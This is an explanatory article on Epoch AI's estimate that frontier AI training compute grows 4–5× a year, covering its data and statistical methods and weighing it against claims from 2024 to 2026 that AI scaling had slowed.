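# Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows 4–5× a year, as a reply to claims of a slowdown

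## How Epoch AI measured the growth of training compute, 2010 to May 2024

AI developers have improved their models largely by training them with more computation each year, but since at least 2021 some researchers have argued that this growth is slowing or has stopped. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. This estimate has become a common reply to claims that AI has stalled.

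Some people who claim a slowdown mean that developers have stopped increasing training compute, others that extra compute no longer improves models much, and others that the growth must soon reach a limit. Epoch AI measured only the growth of training compute, so its estimate bears directly on the first claim and only indirectly on the other two.

### Training compute and its growth rate

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), roughly a single addition or multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

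A language model goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. All major general-purpose models now go through RL to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, in the news outlet Transformer. This use of RL was not yet standard in the period that Sevilla and Roldán studied.

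At 4× a year, training compute doubles every six months and is 64 times as large after three years. At 5× a year, it doubles about every five months and is 125 times as large after three years, nearly twice as much as at 4×. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, still shows 5× a year for frontier language models.

Developers often do not publish how much compute they used, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. *Estimation*, a guide to Epoch's database, describes two main methods. The first counts the operations used in training. For each piece of text, a model uses about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to process the text, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × pieces of text × passes through the data. The second method estimates compute from the type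 of chip used and how long it ran. For example, OpenAI reported that its Image GPT model took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch assumed that the chips ran at 30% of that peak, which gives 8.1e21 FLOP.

Epoch AI sorts these estimates into classes by how precise they are. The 90% confidence range is within a factor of 3 where the developer has disclosed most of the details, a factor of 10 where some are ambiguous, and a factor of about 31 where the estimate is speculative. The guide's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

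### Estimates from 2018 to 2023

Early attempts to measure the trend gave very different answers. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post better known as *AI and Compute*, estimated that training compute had grown about 10× a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. OpenAI's researchers had only 15 systems and aimed to estimate the compute of each within a factor of 2 or 3, a tolerable error when the total rise is so large.

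The trend slowed almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, also concluded that developers could not sustain the growth rate OpenAI had reported for long.

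Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explained most of the disagreement in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), using a larger dataset of 123 systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with roughly every 20 months before then. When they restricted their data to nearly the same years as OpenAI's, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. OpenAI's estimate was apparently accurate enough for those years, but compute grew unusually fast during them.

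Sevilla and colleagues preferred to split the data in two. Ordinary models kept doubling every six months or so, while a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, doubled only about every ten months, or 2.3× a year. They had fewer than 20 of these very large models and warned that the slower rate might be noise. If it was real, they suggested, it could be explained by the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies had kept private.

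Before 2024, the most explicit finding of a slowdown came from Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Scaling AI* (2023), Lohn took the models in Epoch's database that used at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder, and compared a straight trend line with one that bends, using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra complexity. A BIC difference between 5 and 10 already counts as strong evidence, and Lohn's was 32 in favor of the bend, which Epoch later placed at around 2017. Lohn also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's flagship models, which were about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1,000 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lohn attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns, with each further improvement requiring more compute, but developers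 may accept that explanation and still keep increasing the compute they use.

### Data and method of the 2024 estimate

Sevilla and Roldán had 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper for the years since 2010. A model counted as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognized test, it was historically important, or many people used it. Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000 and begun counting models that were expensive to train, according to its current guide, *Inclusion*, so newer estimates of the trend come from a slightly different kind of sample.

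Sevilla and Roldán counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The 2022 paper had instead picked models that stood well above the average of their time. On the 2024 data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7× a year for the largest models (90% CI: 3.4× to 4.0×), and the new one gives 5.3×. Epoch AI also tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44×.

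The calculation is simple. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes a straight line when one plots its logarithm against time, so the authors fitted

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (year)

and read the yearly growth as 10 to the power b. A slope of 0.61, for instance, means growth of 4.1× a year.

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in the slope by bootstrapping. It drew models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, to make a new sample of the same size, then fitted the line again. It did this 1,000 times and took the middle 90% of the slopes as the 90% confidence interval. The interval shows how much the slope depends on which models happen to be in the database, but it would not reveal an error that many estimates share. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the line would move up without changing slope, but if the errors got steadily worse as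 companies disclosed less, the slope would be wrong.

Epoch AI also tested whether a straight line was the right shape. It tried a line that changes slope at some date, a line that breaks and jumps, and a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps accelerating. For the first two, it chose the date that gave the best BIC score, with at least ten models on each side. It compared the shapes by BIC and by cross-validation, which means fitting each one to nine tenths of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest.

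### Results, and how far they depend on the authors' choices

These are the growth rates that Epoch AI reported, with the doubling times that follow from them:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% CI | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× | 5.9 months |
| Notable models, recent | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5× to 11.8× | 5.6 months |
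| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's largest models | Aug 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 2.5× to 10.2× | 5.0 months |
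| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9× | 3.8× to 6.1× | 5.2 months |
| Meta AI's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1× | 4.8× to 10.1× | 4.2 months |

(The authors are not consistent about two of these intervals, the ones for the ten largest language models and for Meta AI: their text calls them 90% ranges and their summary calls them 80% ranges.)

Epoch AI's 4–5× figure summarizes several results in or near that range rather than coming from a single calculation, and it leaves out rates that Epoch AI thought had a special explanation. The clearest example is the 9.5× rate for language models. These models were small in 2017 and grew quickly for a few years as they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. They reached the frontier around the middle of 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, and their growth fell to about 5×. The 5× rate is itself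 uncertain, since fitting a line with a jump in it gives 6.7× for the same years. The estimates for individual companies lend some support to the 4–5× range, but their intervals are wide and Meta's estimate is well above it.

Sevilla and Roldán found that growth slowed for frontier models, which people who cite their figure as proof that nothing has slowed down tend to miss. For notable models as a whole, a straight line fit about as well as any other shape. For frontier models, a line that bends in early 2018 fit better than a straight one in every resampled dataset. Frontier growth was 4.2× a year after the bend and had been faster before it, at about 6.9× a year based on a single line fitted from 2010 to June 2020. Epoch AI and Lohn agree that frontier growth slowed, but they used the same database, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

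Sevilla and Roldán offered one possible reason, though they said they were not confident in it. Until about 2018, researchers were running experiments that were small for the hardware available, so once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing chips. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer.

The growth rate after 2018 is also uncertain. The 4.2× estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to generate training data by simulating games. Epoch AI considered them unrepresentative of modern machine learning, which seems reasonable, but they were so large for their time that they strongly affect the fitted trend. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower after it, and lowers the recent rate to 3.3× a year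 (90% CI: 2.8× to 4.1×). That lower rate assumes the trend can change slope but not jump. Allowing a jump raises the rate with both systems included to 4.4× and slightly improves the BIC score. The plausible range for frontier growth after 2018 therefore runs from a little over 3× to nearly 5× a year, with the headline figure toward its upper end.

The table's row for February 2022 to May 2024 is the most relevant to the dispute about a slowdown, because it covers only the period since the previous study. Its central estimate of 4.4× a year suggests that the growth rate had not changed, but the interval runs from 1.5× to 11.8×. Over those two and a quarter years, growth at the low end would have raised training compute about 2.5-fold, and growth at the high end about 250-fold. The data were therefore as consistent with a sharp slowdown after early 2022 as with a sharp acceleration. In May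 2024, the estimate was good evidence about the long trend but weak evidence about the latest two years.

### The check against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Sevilla and Roldán also checked their figure without using statistics. They started from GPT-3, which took about 3e23 FLOP to train and came out in late May 2020, and calculated how much compute the largest later models would have used if training compute had grown 4× or 5× a year.

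GPT-4 came out about 2.8 years after GPT-3. At 4× a year, training compute would have grown about 48-fold over that time, to 1e25 FLOP, and at 5× a year about 90-fold, to 3e25. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2e25. Google's Gemini Ultra followed in December 2023, three and a half years after GPT-3. The same two rates would give 4e25 and 8e25 FLOP, and Epoch estimates that it used 5e25. These estimates imply that compute grew about 4.5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4.3× a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

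The match is good, but the test is weaker than it may look because the authors already knew the answer when they chose the rates. They acknowledged this and asked what they would have predicted with only the data available before GPT-3. That data gave growth rates of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models, so the forecast for GPT-4 would have ranged from about 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP. The true value falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to have helped a forecaster much.

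The growth rate also depends on the starting point. AlphaGo Zero used about two thirds as much compute as GPT-3 and came out two and a half years earlier, so growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 is only a little over 2× a year. The trend is therefore much slower if the AlphaGo systems belong in the series. GPT-4's compute is also a speculative estimate, a class for which Epoch AI allows errors of up to 31-fold. An error that large could put growth since GPT-3 as low as 1.3× or as high as 15× a year. Such an error is unlikely, and Gemini Ultra gives nearly the same rate as GPT-4, but two models are not enough to support the argument without the longer trend.

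Sevilla and Roldán recommended summarizing recent growth as 4–5× a year and using that rate as a baseline for forecasts, adjusted for possible bottlenecks or speed-ups. They thought the rate would probably hold in the near future unless new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs changed it, and they were still studying whether shortages of data, investment, electricity or chips would slow it.

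## Claims that scaling had stalled, and what the growth figure answers, 2024 to 2025

Six months after Sevilla and Roldán published their estimate, several news outlets reported that the newest models at the leading AI companies had disappointed their developers. The reports set off a long argument about whether scaling had stalled. Most sceptics said that extra compute was improving models less than it used to, and hardly any said that developers had stopped adding compute.

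### The claims of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. The main evidence was Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and did not reliably beat it at programming. Bloomberg reported, in a story that NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus improved on the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost should have produced.

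These are claims that more compute has stopped helping, or at least helps less. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that companies were still increasing the computing power, data and time they put into training. The education company DeepLearning.AI likewise wrote in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* that the new models disappointed despite more processing power. The evidence was thin, since it came largely from anonymous employees and included no figures for how much compute Orion had used or how well it was expected to perform. Orion had reportedly matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, which could even count as good news.

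"Diminishing returns" is also an ambiguous phrase, because returns to compute have always diminished. Under the scaling laws that AI developers rely on, a model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant proportion each time they multiply compute by a given factor, so each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, therefore reserves the term for results worse than those laws predict. By that standard, a model could use ten times as much compute as its predecessor, seem only slightly better, and still perform as the laws predict.

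The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", took the reports as vindication. In *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*, he quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said that companies were adding chips at the same rate as before without getting the gains in intelligence. Andreessen assumed that compute was still growing, which the 4–5× figure supports, but the figure doesn't measure gains in intelligence. Marcus also predicted that the companies would struggle to make a profit and that investors might abandon them quickly, which amounts to a claim that growth in compute must soon end for lack of money.

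Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, made two different claims about a month apart. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (*OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI*, 2024), which is a claim about the effect of adding compute. In December he told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). He reasoned that compute was growing while data was not, "because we have but one internet". In the transcript Yang reproduces in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, Sutskever credits the growth of compute to better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, and compares data to a fossil fuel.

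In December, Sutskever claimed that pretraining would reach a limit as developers ran short of text. His argument depends on compute growing quickly, because the faster developers scale up, the sooner they run short. The 4–5× figure therefore supports his argument. He also didn't predict that AI would stop improving, and he listed agents, artificially generated data and longer computation at the time of answering as possible successors to pretraining.

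### What a historical growth rate can refute

A growth rate measured over past years can refute only the claim that compute had stopped growing during those years. Sevilla and Roldán's data end in May 2024, before the reports about Orion, and the interval around their estimate for the last two years of that data was too wide to rule out a slowdown. If extra compute no longer improves models, faster growth only means that companies are wasting more money. If growth must soon hit a limit, the past rate shows that developers overcame earlier obstacles, but also that they are approaching the next one quickly.

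Marcus had already made a version of this objection in April 2024. The business professor Ethan Mollick had cited a study as evidence that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus pointed out that the study measured how much compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, not how fast capabilities improve. Training compute is also an input, so its growth shows progress in AI only if compute still improves models at roughly the old rate.

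Sevilla and Roldán had reasons to assume that more compute still led to more capable models. They cited an estimate that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from greater scale, and they called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. But the sceptics of November 2024 were disputing whether that relationship still held, and the growth rate of training compute cannot settle that question.

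Sevilla and Roldán were replying to claims of a slowdown, including Lohn's. They wrote that their article "argues for a growth trend that has not slowed down in recent years", and inferred that 4–5× a year was a sensible baseline for the future. The qualifier "in recent years" is needed because they had found that frontier growth did slow around 2018. Their sentence is about compute, but in a debate about whether AI has stalled, readers could easily take it to be about AI in general.

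Epoch AI's newer summary of its findings is a better answer to the claim that developers stopped scaling up after GPT-4. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% CI: 4× to 6×), and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. These figures imply that at least one developer was still training much larger models in 2025, but not that those models were the best, and that year they often were not.

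Some people answered the sceptics without using the growth rate. In *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations accepted that the gains from pretraining might be levelling off. But it argued that companies were still getting large gains from later stages of training, and from letting models such as OpenAI's o1 think for longer before they answer. This reply addresses what the sceptics had said, because it is about how much extra compute improves models. Part of it also falls outside the 4–5× figure, which doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions.

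### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, but many people found it underwhelming. In Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and had seen this as "a big disaster".

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to work out how good GPT-4.5 should have been. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. tmychow used them to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as a tenfold increase in that compute over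 GPT-4 would predict. GPT-4.5 therefore passed something close to the test that Gwern's definition calls for. But it also benefited from two years of improvements in data and methods, so compute may not explain all of its gain over GPT-4.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and caused a bigger reaction. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport described it as only marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back an older model, and Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport argued that companies had kept scaling up after GPT-4, seen diminishing returns, and then turned to later stages of training that improved models only in narrower ways.

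Newport, too, claims that more compute has stopped helping. GPT-5 was a poor test of this claim because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this happened, and Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the 2024 estimate, was one of its four authors. Earlier generations of GPT each used around 100 times the compute of the one before. Even at the slower rate of 4–5× a year, a model released in August 2025 would have used roughly 28 to 48 times GPT-4's compute, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4.

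Epoch AI attributed this to how companies divided their compute between the stages of training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Researchers then found how to teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, and tripling the compute for the later stages became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. If pretraining costs $200 million and the later stages cost $2 million, tripling pretraining compute adds $400 million, while tripling compute for the later stages adds only $4 million. Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, though it called this a rough figure based on limited data.

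OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model with RL until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had too little time for either. RL takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs good training tasks, which people must first design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much RL as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

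GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and gave OpenAI's o3 as an example. Set against Grok 4, these estimates imply very different growth rates since GPT-4:

| Model | Released | Training compute relative to GPT-4 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
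| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 10× | about 3.2× |
| o3 | April 2025 | under 3× | under 1.7× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 25× | about 4× |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably under 10× | probably under 2.6× |

All four rows are outside estimates, but the gap between o3 and Grok 4 is too large to ignore. The largest training runs kept growing at about the rate Sevilla and Roldán measured, while the compute behind many of the best models grew much more slowly. Epoch AI explained the difference in a footnote, noting that the models with the most compute are not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

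Epoch AI itself wrote in September 2025 that the scaling of training compute "has slowed", which gives the sceptics some support. At that time, "5× a year" described Grok 4 but not GPT-5. Still, OpenAI's decision to move effort from pretraining to RL is weak evidence that compute had stopped helping. The company did so because an extra unit of compute improved models more in RL, which can be true even when more pretraining still helps. GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

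The episode mainly weakens the case for judging AI progress by training compute. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI found that o1 far outperformed GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics questions without using much more training compute. If models can improve that much with nearly the same compute, a slowdown in compute growth does not show that AI progress has stalled, and continued growth is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

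There is also some doubt about which compute to count. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. And if a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total. RL on language models also involves generating large amounts of text to learn from, which makes Sevilla and Roldán's reason for leaving out AlphaGo Zero harder to defend for the models of 2025 than for those of 2023.

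### How long RL compute could outgrow the total

RL could improve models with little extra compute only while it was a small part of training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written by Josh You in May 2025, estimates how long that could last. OpenAI had said that o3, which came out four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly referred to the RL stage. Once RL makes up most of training compute, it can no longer grow tenfold every few months and can grow only as fast as the total, which the article puts at about 4× a year.

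The time this takes depends on how far behind RL was at the start, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The best clue came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model scored about as well as o1. You cited an estimate that R1's RL stage took about 6e23 FLOP, around 20% of the compute used to pretrain the model underneath it. The largest training runs at the time used more than 1e26 FLOP in total. If total compute is G times as large as RL compute, and RL compute grows tenfold every m months while the total grows 4× a year, then RL catches up after

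log₁₀(G) / (1/m − 0.05) months,

where 0.05 is the monthly growth of the total in powers of ten. For a total of 1e26 FLOP, G is about 170. The formula then gives about 8 months if RL compute grows tenfold every three months, and about 15 months if it takes five. You's own conclusion was that the rapid growth could end within a year or so if RL had started less than a thousandfold behind.

Other reasoning models complicate the estimate. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 1e20 FLOP for RL, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute, and still scored well. It had first learned from worked examples written by an OpenAI model, so Josh You doubted that it said much about o1 or o3. He also thought that developers might run out of suitable problems to train on before they ran out of compute. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the progress so far, in which case progress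 could continue after compute growth slowed.

Josh You wrote that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" once the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) caught up with the frontier of training compute. TechRepublic turned this into a firm forecast about innovation with its headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025). He expected growth in RL compute to fall to 4× a year, the same rate that others cite as proof that nothing has slowed down.

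Epoch AI used the same reasoning in September 2025 to predict that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Once RL took up a large share of training, tripling it would cost nearly as much as tripling the whole budget, so OpenAI could no longer improve its models cheaply by moving compute between stages. Companies had also kept building data centers while their training runs stayed fairly small, which left them room to increase training compute suddenly. Epoch AI expected a return to the earlier growth trend, "though perhaps not for long", and warned that a shortage of good text or RL tasks could prevent it.

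OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, are consistent with the prediction but do not confirm it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Calculating total compute also requires knowing how long the chips ran and how efficiently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and RL, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. Newport's suggestion in August 2025 that AI might stay about as good as it was for a while turned out to be wrong within the following year, regardless of how much of the improvement came from compute.

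### A slowdown in parameters

In spring 2026 the market research firm Omdia reported a slowdown in the growth of frontier models' parameter counts. *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026) puts that growth at only about 5% a year since 2021, after a more than hundredfold increase between 2019 and 2021. This finding is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, which counts the operations used in training.

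Developers can greatly increase pretraining compute by training models of the same size on more text. With parameters growing 5% a year, compute would still grow 4× a year if developers used about 3.8 times as much text each year, counting repeated passes. RL adds compute without adding parameters. Omdia's figure is therefore compatible with almost any rate of growth in compute.

It does suggest that developers stopped scaling up in the way researchers once recommended. Under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws, as DeepLearning.AI summarizes them, a developer with four times the compute should double both model size and the amount of training data. With compute growing 4× a year, parameters would have grown 32-fold in five years, compared with about 1.3-fold at Omdia's rate. Part of the gap may come from the parameter counts themselves, which analysts have to estimate because OpenAI and its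 main rivals no longer publish them.

Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell said that earlier slowdowns in model growth had come with "AI winters", periods when the field was in serious trouble, but that there was clearly no AI winter now. He attributed the current slowdown to the rise of agents, which get more of their performance from using software tools and so need less from the model itself.

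## What the evidence of 2026 shows about training compute

Epoch AI's dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, shows training compute growing 5× a year among the five language models with the most compute at any given time since 2020. Compute along that trend has risen about 10,000-fold, which Epoch AI attributes to developers running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones.

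Those two numbers are consistent only over a period of about 5.7 years. At 5× a year, compute would have grown about 60,000-fold from January 2020 to November 2026. The trend line therefore probably leaves out most of the models of 2026, so the 5× figure is better evidence about the years up to 2025 than about 2026.

When Epoch AI relies only on secondhand reports, its estimates can be off by a factor of up to about 31, which is too large an error for a reliable comparison of two models. A trend fitted to many models is less affected by these errors, unless they have grown over time. If Epoch AI's oldest estimates were right and its newest were three times too high, actual growth in compute would be about 4.1× a year. If the newest were ten times too high, it would be about 3.4×.

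### Single models against the trend

The growth rate between two models is (C₂ / C₁)^(1/t), where C₁ and C₂ are their training compute and t is the number of years between their releases.

| From | To | Increase | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2e25, March 2023) | Grok 4 (about 5e26, July 2025) | 25× | 2.3 | about 4× |
| GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra (nearly 1e27, September 2026) | 50× | 3.5 | about 3× |
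| Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 2× | 1.2 | about 1.8× |

The New York Times published the figure for Astra's training compute, nearly 1e27 FLOP, in October 2026. That is plausible for a run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Over three and a half months at 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform about 4e26 operations, and the same number of newer Blackwell chips would perform about 8e26. If the newspaper's figure is right to within a factor of two, growth since GPT-4 was between 2.5× and 3.7× a year. Growth of 4× a year would have put a September 2026 model at 2.6e27 FLOP.

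Part of the gap between these rates and Epoch AI's 5× comes from the starting point. A 10,000-fold rise that ends near Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP must begin around 5e22 FLOP, about a sixth of what GPT-3 used. GPT-3 was well above the trend when it came out, so measuring from GPT-3 to Grok 4 gives an increase of only about 1,700-fold, or 4.3× a year.

The end point, Astra, also determines half the result in a comparison of two models, while in a fitted line it would be one point among many. The line describes the whole period more reliably, but it is slow to reveal a change. If growth had dropped from 5× to 2× a year when Grok 4 came out, a line fitted to evenly spaced models from 2020 to November 2026 would still show about 4.6× a year. The dashboard's figure therefore can't rule out a slowdown since mid-2025, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish one, especially when the leading companies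 have stronger models they haven't released.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used at most 1e26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same statement on X and said that it covered some models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. According to backslashN, McCandlish also confirmed that the total includes RL.

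Anthropic did not say which models it meant, and "most" allows for exceptions among its best models. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov argued that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov thought the statement more likely described the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8. If so, Anthropic's best models may be closer to the compute trend than the disclosure suggests.

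The models it does cover are far below the trend. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-4 would put training compute between 1.8e27 and 3.7e27 FLOP in June 2026, 18 to 37 times 1e26. A model that used 1e26 FLOP had only five times GPT-4's compute more than three years later, or growth of about 1.6× a year.

This doesn't refute Epoch AI's trend, which follows the largest models whether or not they are the best. It would lower the trend only if Epoch AI had counted some of these Claude models among the top five because of estimates that were too high. Epoch AI updated its dashboard a month before the disclosure, so its figure doesn't take the disclosure into account. Outside estimates of Claude's compute can be too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 models with about 3e26 FLOP, and after the disclosure halved the hardware that guess assumed, from the equivalent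 of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

The disclosure is stronger evidence against inferring a model's capability from its training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) covers the argument in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 1e26 FLOP. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A company can therefore need much more compute every year even if its final training runs barely grow.

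Anthropic has a stake in this argument. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 1e26 FLOP, and since June 2026 the company has urged a threshold of 1e25 FLOP for large developers. That stake is a reason to want more detail, such as a figure for each model, but it doesn't make the statement unlikely.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a different measure of progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, and the calculation is simple, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. The developer notes the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over all N tokens:

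loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's test means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to about 47%.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and the evaluation organisation METR fitted a line with one bend to them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years. The size of the acceleration depends on how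 one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

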